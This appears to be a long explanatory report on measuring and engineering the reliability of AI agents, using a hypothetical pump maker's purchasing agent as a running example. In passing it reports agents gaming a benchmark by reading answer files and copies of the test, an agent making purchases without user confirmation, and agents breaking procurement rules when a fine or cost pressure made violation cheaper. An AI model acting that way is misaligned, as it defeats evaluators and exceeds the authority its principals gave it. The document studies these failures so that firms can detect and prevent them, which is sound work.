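The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two existing tests.

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the agent in a customer service job at an airline. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, an earlier flight. The agent has company rules to follow and tools that can look up and change bookings, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. The original set had 50 airline tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of them contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser's group used the other 26. An answer key that marks correct work as wrong makes a justifiably confident agent look overconfident, and calibration improved more than anything else once the bad tasks were gone.

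GAIA has 165 questions that require several steps of web browsing, calculation or reading files, but people find them fairly simple and usually get over 90% right. τ-bench is closer to purchasing, because the agent has to obey rules while changing records that involve money.

The protocol had these parts:

- The researchers ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero for models that allow it.
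- A model rewrote each instruction in five ways that real users might type it, with abbreviations, typos and fragments such as "latest census pls".
- The test software injected a fault, such as a time-out or a server error, into 20% of tool and API calls.
- It also changed date formats, field names and the layout of tool results without changing their meaning.

The τ-bench results on the group's website appear to come from three runs per task instead of the five implied in the paper. GPT-5.5's accuracy there is 79.5%, which is 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks, three times each). No whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) would give that figure, and the other models' figures also fit 78 runs. The smaller number of runs doesn't invalidate the results.

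GAIA had a different problem, because agents could find the answers. The correct answer was in a file they could read, and in many cases they went straight to a website with a copy of the test. Such an agent would seem both accurate and reliable. The group closed these loopholes for the final version. An earlier τ-bench set-up had a similar leak, with test examples in its demonstration file, according to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*. If the pump maker tests its agent on past orders, it should make sure the agent can't look up what the buyers ordered.

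### Small overall gains, uneven across dimensions

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The table gives τ-bench results for four of the models, taken from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from the page for Google's models in its *Provider* series.

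| Model and release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Runs without a violation | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 36% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 95% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 94% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 97% | 0.86 |

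Claude 3 Haiku was almost as consistent as GPT-5.2 because it failed most tasks every time. It still had an overall score of 0.70, which shows that such a score is far too low for deployment.

**Consistency** improved least. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83, which is what an agent would get if its three runs agreed on 21 of the 26 tasks. An airline customer with one of the other five requests could get a different answer by calling again. On GAIA, which leaves the agent more freedom, GPT-5.5's combined consistency score falls from 0.84 to 0.61, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied their order.

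**Robustness** to faults and format changes was close to the maximum for most models. The result for faults is less impressive than it sounds because, in the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The chance of recovery is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls. According to the paper, the format changes it tested cover only a small part of those agents meet in practice.

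Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording matters less on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense for any request. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search. A purchasing agent with a fixed set of tools probably does work closer to the τ-bench tasks, unless it also has to search for new suppliers.

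**Calibration** got much better, and the Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, did not improve consistently. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash's discrimination was barely better than chance. If the pump maker had that model send its least confident orders to a buyer, the buyer would find few more errors than by checking orders at random. GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 would make the checks more useful, but many of its failures would still have high confidence and go unchecked.

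**Safety** improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. GPT-5.5's violations were only slightly milder, with an average severity of 0.6 against 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku. A medium violation counts as 0.5, so GPT-5.5 must have committed at least one that the judge rated as high.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. That should worry a purchasing department. But amounts are among the easiest things to check with ordinary software. The pump maker's ERP system can multiply 200 seals by 12 euros and reject any order with a different total.

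Rabanser and colleagues argue that these metrics could have given warning of real failures, such as when OpenAI's agent Operator bought something in 2025 without the user's confirmation. A compliance test would count such purchases. But the group did not test the pre-release version of Operator, so it can show only that the metrics cover this kind of failure, not that a test of reasonable size would have found this one.

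### How errors add up over many steps

Success rates for whole tasks also hide how accurate each step has to be. Suppose an order takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance of a faultless order is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

so nearly one order in five contains a mistake. For 99% of orders to be faultless, the agent could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

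This calculation underestimates an agent's reliability when the agent can correct its mistakes. If it notices and corrects half of them, the effective error rate per step falls to 0.5% and the chance of success rises to about 90%. If it corrects nine out of ten, the chance is 98%. Some mistakes also don't matter, such as looking up the same stock level twice. If the errors cluster in a few difficult orders, more orders will be free of errors than the formula predicts.

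An agent can recover from a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can still undo it. A time-out is easy to notice, and the agent can try again, unless it misreads the error as "no results found" and concludes that no supplier stocks the seal it is trying to order. A price copied from a superseded quote is harder to notice because it looks like any other price. Even if the agent notices it after sending the order, it may be too late to undo the mistake.

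The formula can also overestimate reliability, because a mistake early in a task may make later ones more likely. An agent that records a wrong lead time in its notes will base its next decisions on it. In the Beer Game, small differences in early orders grew into large ones later. Similarly, Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat conversations in 2023 because the chatbot's behaviour became stranger in long ones. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors grow over long tasks as an open question and suggest measuring how far an agent's understanding of the situation drifts from the facts.

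All models were less accurate on GAIA's hardest questions, which take six or more steps, than on its easiest, which take one or two. This fits the idea that errors add up over multiple steps but doesn't prove it, because the individual steps in the hardest questions are probably harder too.

More recent models still have difficulty with long tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 professional workflows. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them, with an average score of 77.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% with an average of 71.6%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% with an average of 73.1%. The gap between pass rates and average scores suggests that agents often do most of a job correctly but fail because of the rest. In a purchase order, choosing the right seal and the right supplier is useless if the agent has the seal sent to the wrong factory.

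### Is a separate measure of reliability necessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in important ways. They accept that reliability scores would be redundant for a perfectly accurate agent, because it would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from that point.

The mathematics partly supports the objection. An agent with average accuracy a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, the score can range from 0.36 for the erratic agent to 1 for the steady one. At 99%, it must be at least 0.96, so it adds little information.

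The predictability score depends on accuracy even more directly. An agent that always reports its average success rate, a, as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a), even though it can't distinguish its successes from its failures. That is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. At GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench, this constant guess would score 0.837. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, so its self-assessments did only slightly better. Some of the rise in measured reliability therefore comes from the rise in accuracy, which makes the small overall gains more striking.

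But 99% accuracy would not be enough for an agent that works alone, because the pump maker would still get 500 wrong orders out of 50,000 a year. Rabanser and colleagues think that in high-stakes work, reliability stops mattering as a separate issue only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. At 99.9% the pump maker would have 50 wrong orders a year, and at 99.999% one every two years. Even then it would want to know how serious the remaining errors were.

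Whether reliability is really improving slowly depends on the scale. The researchers point out that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that forecast because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the one from 99% to 99.9%. On that view, the right thing to compare is how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removes. Google's Flash models allow a rough comparison over 13 months:

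| From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash | Fall in the failure rate | Fall in the reliability shortfall (1 minus the score) |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 53% | 50% |
| GAIA | 61% | 38% |

Reliability improved almost as fast as accuracy on τ-bench but much more slowly on GAIA. This is only one line of models, but it suggests that reliability lags mainly in open-ended work. A firm that gives its agent a narrow task and few tools may see both improve at nearly the same rate.

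The group has not published results for any model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and there is little evidence about the several generations that have appeared since. Snorkel's pass rates match whole numbers of its 122 tasks (56 for Gemini 4 Carbon), which suggests that each agent tried each task once and that the rates therefore don't measure consistency. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which covers the successor to τ-bench, the older GPT-5.1 was in first place on airline tasks in November 2026, with 80.0%. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the companies that host models, because the same model can perform differently on different companies' computers. A pump maker that switches to a cheaper host should therefore repeat its tests, even if the model's name stays the same.

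### Variety, narrow tests and a model as judge

Consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that suggests names for a new pump should not produce the same ten every time, and one searching for a replacement foundry may do better if it tries several approaches. Rabanser and colleagues reply that firms can weight the metrics differently or drop those that don't suit the task. This is reasonable for trajectory consistency, since taking different routes to the same correct order does little harm. But changing the weights or dropping metrics also makes the overall score less meaningful, because two firms could rank the same agents differently. The individual metrics are more useful for choosing an agent than their average.

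The narrow range of tests is a more serious limitation. Airline bookings and trivia-like questions are a small sample of what agents do, and neither involves suppliers, lead times or stock. The researchers also used only one scaffold per test, and they acknowledge that another could give quite different results. Their zero-randomness setting may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The researchers did choose their metrics before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that showed slow progress. But a manufacturer can't infer from these results how often GPT-5.5 would order the wrong seal, and the researchers advise firms to build evaluations from their own data.

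The pump maker, for example, could run the agent five times on each of 100 past orders, using a copy of the ERP data. After these 500 runs, it could repeat the test with reworded requests and a few failed tool calls. Its engineers could then list the orders on which the runs disagreed, which would probably be more useful to them than any score.

The safety results rely on a language model, GPT-4o, to decide which runs broke a rule and how badly. GPT-4o is older than most of the models it judged and can make mistakes. The metric also converts its ratings into scores leniently. The judge's instructions describe a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the metric counts such an error as medium, with half the weight. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the judge and plan to add measures that people have checked or that need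 no judge.

A purchasing department can avoid much of this difficulty because its records show whether an order exceeded its limit, went to an unapproved supplier or had the wrong total. A short program can count these violations. The firm needs a person or a model only for vaguer rules, such as a ban on pressing suppliers unfairly.

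## Which methods of reliability engineering carry over to agents?

A short program can count the pump maker's wrong orders, but the firm still has to find out what went wrong, fix it and judge whether the fix worked. Engineers have done this with machines for decades, and the pump maker presumably does it with its own pumps. Pan and colleagues argue that the same methods work for agents if engineers reinterpret three terms. Stress comes from reworded requests, bad data and failed tools instead of heat and vibration. A repair can be a retrained model, a revised rule or a tighter limit. Exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, is counted in tool calls or task-hours instead of running hours.

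| Method | For a pump | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | List how the seal, shaft and motor can fail | List how data, tools, memory and decisions can fail |
| Accelerated testing | Run the pump hotter than normal | Feed the agent bad data and break its tools |
| Field monitoring | Track leaks per 1,000 running hours | Track wrong orders per 1,000 orders |
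| Failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) | Trace each leak to its cause and fix it | Trace each wrong order to its cause and fix it |
| Reliability growth | Check that leaks become rarer after each fix | Check that wrong orders become rarer after each fix |

The methods for finding and fixing failures carry over well to agents. Predicting how often an agent will fail is harder, because the usual calculations assume that failures are independent and that the product stays the same, and neither assumption is safe for an agent.

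### The reliability triangle

Pan and colleagues draw the failure definition, operational envelope and evidence behind a reliability claim as a triangle. The pump maker might claim that its agent will get the part, quantity, supplier, price or delivery address wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders. The claim would cover orders for standard parts from the company's 40 approved suppliers over the next three months. These errors are the failure definition, and the period, parts and suppliers form the envelope. The evidence would be test results and purchasing records for the same version of the agent.

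In defining failure, Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent notices that it lacks information and hands the task to a person. That makes sense as long as the firm also counts the handovers, because an agent that handed over every order would never be counted as failing. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. This is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model may produce its written reasoning afterwards to justify the answer. The pump maker could more easily check whether the price on the order came from the current price list.

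### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels:

- **Component:** the model, a data source or a tool breaks or gives a wrong result.
- **Operating loop:** each output looks plausible, but the agent picks the wrong tool, trusts an old note, skips a check or retries endlessly.
- **Conduct:** the agent's actions exceed its authority or violate requirements such as honesty, privacy or safety.
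- **Network and governance:** agents pass errors to one another, or the organisation has no effective way of catching them.

A single incident can involve all four. Suppose a faulty connector sends the pump maker's agent last year's price list. The agent doesn't check the date and orders from a cheap supplier that the firm has since removed from its approved list. A second agent, running the same model, reviews and approves the order, and no employee is responsible for keeping the price list current. A better model might have detected the old date, but the connector would still be faulty and no one would be responsible for the list.

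### An FMEA for the purchasing agent

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes FMEA as a method that works forwards. Engineers take each component or function, ask how it could fail, and follow the effects through the system. For the purchasing agent, four rows of the resulting table might look like this:

| Failure | Possible cause | Effect | Detection signal | Control |
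|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale price list | Connector sends an old copy | Firm orders at a price the supplier no longer offers | Invoice and order disagree | Software rejects lists past their expiry date |
| Duplicate order after a time-out | ERP system creates the order, but its reply gets lost and the agent tries again | 400 seals arrive instead of 200 | Two orders for one purchase request | Unique key for each order, and a query to the ERP system before any retry |
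| Wrong supplier | Two suppliers have similar names | Unsuitable seals stop the assembly line | Supplier isn't approved for that part | ERP system accepts only approved pairs of part and supplier |
| Missing order | Software records a failed request to the model as "order nothing" | Firm runs out of seals | Unusually long gap between orders | Software alerts a buyer to every failed request |

The stale price list is hard to detect because nothing crashes. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests such failures separately from time-outs and malformed data, by replacing a tool's correct output with a wrong but plausible one. An agent can fail this test even if it handles every error message correctly.

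If the reply to an order gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the order exists. Trying again may duplicate it, and moving on may leave the firm without seals. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, reproduced this fault in a test system that handled alerts, support tickets and case files. When a reply was lost or late, each of three simpler versions of the software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the version with full safeguards never repeated it.

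The 66% duplication rate depends on the mix of actions in the test, so a firm shouldn't expect the same rate. The simpler versions duplicated every alert and every ticket update, but they never moved a case to its next stage twice, because the system rejects that request if the case has already moved. The pump maker could copy this by having the ERP system refuse a second order for the same purchase request. Xu also cautions that the trials reused a small number of constructed cases, so they were not 100 independent observations.

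The study distinguishes idempotency from reconciliation. Idempotency means that sending a request twice has the same effect as sending it once, usually because the receiving system recognises a unique key. Reconciliation means checking the receiving system to find out what happened. With idempotency alone, the software created no duplicates but could not establish the outcome in any of the trials that ran. The pump maker would have at most one order but would not know whether it had any.

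Full safeguards cut the speed to about a seventh of the simplest version's, but the slower of two test computers still completed three actions a second, which is plenty for purchasing. The safeguards also kept each action open until its record was saved, so when Xu made the record-keeping fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed open. That is probably right for orders if a buyer gets an alert.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

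Engineers often rank the rows of an FMEA by scoring each one for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts this to agents by multiplying severity, probability and exposure. The scores are usually ordinal, so they rank failures without showing how far apart they are. Multiplying them assumes that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2, when the actual difference may be a factor of a thousand.

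Suppose the pump maker scores severity and frequency from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. A stale price gets 2 for severity and 4 for frequency, which makes 8. A wrong supplier gets 4 and 1, which makes 4, so the stale price looks like the bigger problem. But if a stale price costs 100 euros and happens 50 times a year, the expected loss is 5,000 euros a year. If a wrong supplier stops the assembly line once in ten years at a cost of 100,000 euros, the expected loss is 10,000 euros a year, so the scores rank the two errors in the wrong order.

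Estimates in euros are better where the firm can make them, but even these can hide a loss that the firm could not survive. The firm should therefore deal with potentially ruinous failures first, whatever their product. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* partly does this by using severity to decide which failures a person must review.

An FMEA also lists only the failures that somebody thought of. This is a bigger weakness for an agent than for a valve, because an agent that reads free text can go wrong in far more ways. The first version of an agent's FMEA is therefore mostly a list of things to test.

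### Accelerated testing and fault injection

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that some failures are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Accelerated testing makes them happen sooner. Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this: running more tasks in the same time, making the input worse, and making the environment worse. The pump maker could replay a year of orders in a weekend, mix superseded quotes into them, and make the ERP system time out.

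Fault injection means deliberately breaking a system to see how it responds. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues tested agents this way in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026). The agents were connected to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for such connections. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects, sorted the reported failures, and injected faults in the same proportions. Across 25 tasks, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

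The agents still finished more than nine out of ten runs, so a firm that counted only crashes would have missed most of the damage. The model with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its normal score than the one with 20 billion. The software around the model seemed to make more difference, although the evidence was only suggestive. Both models came from one family, so the result may not hold for other families.

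Models handled faults much better in the tests by Rabanser's group, probably in part because the software there retried failed calls before the agent saw an error. Retrying works for a brief time-out, but about 91% of the faults in the newer study were permanent, so the same call would keep failing. The pump maker should test both brief and permanent faults, because an agent that only retries can't order seals through a connector that has permanently failed.

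The proportions in the study are not failure rates, because people are more likely to report persistent faults they can reproduce, and the discussions don't show how many tool calls worked. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress profile. Accelerated tests of agents generally have the same limit. Engineers can often convert hours at high temperature into years of normal wear for a rubber seal, but they have no comparable conversion for agents. If an agent gets 20% of orders wrong with broken tools, the firm learns which weaknesses to fix but not how many orders will go wrong in an ordinary week.

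### Monitoring, FRACAS and reliability growth

Ordinary weeks have to supply that number. Field monitoring compares the agent's orders with invoices, deliveries and buyers' corrections, and looks for early signs such as a jump in tool errors. FRACAS then turns each failure into a repair. Suppose the agent orders 200 seals in the wrong material:

1. A buyer records the failure, its cost, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools.
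2. Engineers read the trajectory and find that the agent confused two part numbers that differ by one letter.
3. They change the ERP system so that it compares the material on the order with the material in the request.
4. They add the case to the test set and the FMEA, and rerun the older cases to make sure the change broke nothing else.
5. They watch whether wrong-material orders become rarer.

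Engineers call it reliability growth when failures become rarer as repairs accumulate. To show growth, the firm has to divide the number of failures by exposure, such as the number of orders. If the pump maker had 12 wrong orders out of 4,000 in March and 15 out of 6,000 in June, the number of wrong orders rose but the rate fell from 3 to 2.5 per 1,000.

Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with self-driving cars, because they found no public field records of agents that include exposure. Companies testing such cars in California must report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. The data cover four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. For company m in month t, the model is

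$$N_{mt} \sim \text{Poisson}\left(e^{\alpha_m + \beta_m t}\, x_{mt}\right)$$

where N is the number of disengagements and x is the number of miles driven. The coefficient β shows how the rate per mile changes from month to month, and a negative value means reliability growth.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Variance relative to the Poisson model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
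| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove much further than the others. Zoox had about a quarter as many, at seven times the rate.

The last column shows why ordinary error bars can be too narrow. A Poisson model assumes that events occur independently at a given rate, so the variance of the counts equals their average. The variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times their average, so its error bars should be wider by a factor of the square root of 2.03, or about 1.4. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly with ordinary error bars, but with the wider ones, the data fit anything from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of 1%. Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear improvement.

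Purchasing errors probably cluster too. One outdated price list could cause errors in 30 orders in an afternoon. The firm would do better to count these as one event, because treating them as 30 independent failures would make it far too confident in its estimate.

Disengagements are also only an indirect measure of safety, because they aren't crashes and don't include dangerous driving in which nobody took over. Buyers' corrections have the same weakness, because they include only the mistakes that buyers noticed. Public collections of AI incidents are even less useful for estimating failure rates, because they don't record how often agents worked properly, but they can suggest failure modes to add to the FMEA.

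### How much testing is enough?

Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each order, independently of the others. The chance that n orders in a row succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the firm needs enough clean orders that such a record would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate were p or higher:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

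The approximation works because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 50,000 orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 years |

Showing that an agent fails at most once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. The agent must also be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 orders has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

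The runs also have to be independent. The pump maker could reach 3,000 runs by testing the agent 30 times on each of 100 past orders, but that would mainly show how the agent handles those orders. It would be weak evidence about the next order from a supplier not represented in them.

Deciding when to stop a test is another source of error. If engineers check the results every day and stop as soon as they look good, they will sometimes stop during a lucky streak. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) accounts for this by treating the test as a series of bets. To show that an agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, for example, the tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. An agent that succeeds no more than 80% of the time has at most a 5% chance of ever raising the stake to 20, so the tester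 can check at any time and certify the agent once it reaches that level. This takes at least 26 successes, compared with 14 runs without a failure if the firm fixes the length of the test beforehand.

### When copies fail together

A second check might avoid the need for six years of testing if the checker's failures are independent of the agent's. For example, if the agent makes a serious mistake in one order in 1,000 and the checker misses one mistake in 100, only one order in 100,000 goes wrong undetected. The pump maker could support that figure with roughly 3,000 orders without a serious mistake and 300 mistakes that the checker caught.

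Everything depends on the independence. If two checkers each miss a share m of the mistakes, and φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m)$$

Two checkers that each miss 5% of errors jointly miss 0.25% if their misses are independent (correlation φ = 0) and 5% if they are fully dependent (φ = 1), in which case the second checker adds nothing. At φ = 0.6, they jointly miss 3.1%, so most of the benefit of a second independent checker is lost.

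Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this dependence on retail and financial tasks, such as calculating order totals and applying refund rules, which ordinary software could grade. In the main test, one agent passed its work to another, and both ran the same small model from Mistral. One agent failed on 39.4% of the 6,000 tasks and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Of the tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%.

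Some of that overlap could come from the first agent's errors spoiling the second agent's work. But in a separate test, agents that ran the same model and never saw each other's output still failed together in 83% to 85% of the cases where either failed. Switching the second agent in the main test to a Google model lowered the overlap from 90% to 79%. Using a different model therefore helped, but choosing one from a different vendor brought no reliable further benefit. Much of the remaining overlap probably comes from tasks that are hard for any small model.

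A stronger model makes joint failures rarer, but the two agents' failures are still not independent. When the first agent ran Grok 4.5, it failed on 1.7% of 1,901 tasks, and the Mistral agent after it failed on 5.9%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed on the same task about twice, but this happened 33 times.

*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports the same pattern in two programs that sort cases by urgency using older statistical methods rather than language models. The two were wrong on the same case 13.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% if their errors had been independent. About 91% of the dangerous errors, in which the system rated a case as less serious than it was, occurred when the programs agreed. A firm that calls in a person only when its checkers disagree would miss nearly all of these errors.

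Adding more models has limits too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Voting could not have solved those problems, because no model had the right answer. The sample of 17 is small, and some of those problems may have had faulty answer keys. Still, a firm that measures how often pairs of checkers fail together could badly underestimate how often all of them do.

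Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models constructed their answers to open-ended questions and selected groups of five that differed most in this respect. When these groups answered other tests by majority vote, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than multiplying the models' error rates would suggest.

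The pump maker would gain more from a check that uses different information. Pan and colleagues point out that a stage with no new evidence only reprocesses what the earlier stages had. A second model that reads the same stale price list is likely to approve the same wrong price. A program that compares the order with the supplier's current contract can catch the error, because it doesn't depend on the list or the model.

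### When evidence expires

A manufacturer can test a pump design for years because the design stays the same. The pump maker's agent may get a new model twice a year, so each version would handle about 25,000 orders. Even if none of them failed, the firm could use the 3/p rule to exclude only failure rates above about one in 8,300. It could never show a rate of one in 100,000 from its own orders, because each version would be replaced before it had handled enough of them.

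A firm can keep its reliability evidence valid for longer by using the same version of the model for as long as the provider allows and by changing one thing at a time. When the model does change, tests of the ERP system's spending limit remain valid because the limit doesn't depend on the model, but the firm has to rebuild the agent's record of choosing the right supplier.

Memory makes it harder to tell when an agent has changed. If the agent saves a note after every order, its behaviour on the next order may differ even though nobody changed the model or prompt. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every lasting change that a system makes to itself as a repair, with a version number and independent tests. That would be excessive for each note about a late delivery. The pump maker could instead collect new notes separately and test them as a batch before the agent may use them.

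### Can a firm predict that an agent is getting worse?

If evidence about an agent's reliability keeps going out of date, a warning that the agent is about to fail would be valuable. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that agents get worse even within a single task. On long tasks, nine models got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third. Shortening the history available to the model, which some firms do to save money, made the decline steeper. The tasks were artificial and the models old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform. They are better evidence that a firm should test agents on tasks as long as its real ones.

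*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index for measuring agents' gradual decline over many interactions. It reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions in simulated workflows. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, so a firm can't use it to decide how often to restart or retest an agent.

In the most ambitious proposal, *ADE-PRF*, Liu (2026) combined 20 signals from running agents into a health score from 0 to 100 and tried to predict it eight hours ahead. The best method was off by 1.228 points on average, compared with 1.229 for assuming that the score would stay the same. When the score changed by at least five points, which is when a warning would matter most, the prediction was slightly worse than assuming no change (5.95 against 5.87).

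The method predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, but always predicting a fall would have done as well, because the score fell in 76.8% of cases. The trial ran for only 15 days on one platform, and Liu acknowledges that predicting the score is different from predicting a failure.

For now, the pump maker would do better to measure the agent's work directly. Every night, it could have the agent redo 20 past orders with known answers on a copy of the ERP data. Pan and colleagues list errors on such "sentinel" cases among the signs that conditions have changed. If an agent that normally gets all 20 right gets three wrong, the buyers can take over before the next morning's orders go out. But a set that small will usually miss a fault that affects only one order in 1,000.

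## How can an agent be held to company policy and law?

Having the pump maker's agent redo 20 old orders every night shows whether it still buys the right seals. It probably doesn't show whether the agent would buy from a sanctioned company that offered the lowest price, because the old orders are unlikely to include one. The firm needs a way to make the agent follow rules in untested situations. It can write the rules into the agent's instructions, have a second model review proposed actions, or put a policy enforcement point between the agent and the ERP system.

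### Rules in the agent's instructions

Adding a company rule to the agent's prompt takes a minute, causes almost no delay, and works even for rules too vague for a program to enforce, such as "be polite to suppliers". The model processes the rule on every turn, but it also processes everything else in the prompt, including goals that may conflict with the rule, such as saving money.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested whether agents follow a rule when a cheaper option would break it. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. Their prompt described a regulation that suppliers should hold ISO 14001, an environmental management certificate, for purchases above 1,000 dollars. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars for toner cartridges, and the cheapest uncertified one charged 2,800. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across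 models. Those rates appear to include prompts that described the rule as optional, so the results for individual conditions are more informative.

When Okamoto and colleagues stated a requirement in the prompt without a penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the firm would save by using the cheapest supplier. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's to 48%, while five models still complied every time. The researchers compare this to a daycare study in which parents collected their children late more often after the daycare introduced a fine, because they saw it as a price. A legal department that mentions a fine to stress a rule may therefore make agents less likely to follow the rule.

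Managers' requests to save money also caused many violations. These were easy to find afterwards because the models mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning in 96% of more than 6,000 violations.

Agents can also stop following prohibitions during a long task. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), the worst-performing model, Mistral Large 3, followed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It followed instructions to include something in its replies 100% of the time throughout. The model can copy a required line from its earlier replies, but a prohibition leaves no such example in them.

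An agent also can't apply a rule without the relevant facts. For example, the rule "never buy from sanctioned companies" is of little use to an agent that can't look up the sanctions list. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) put company rules in the prompt but withheld the facts that decide whether those rules apply. Adding the rules cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke a rule in 15 of its 60 cases, and GPT-5.4 nano in 51 of 60.

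### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model receives the rules and a proposed tool call, then allows the call, refuses it or passes it to a person. The model can apply rules that depend on meaning, for example by detecting that a message to a supplier contains a threat.

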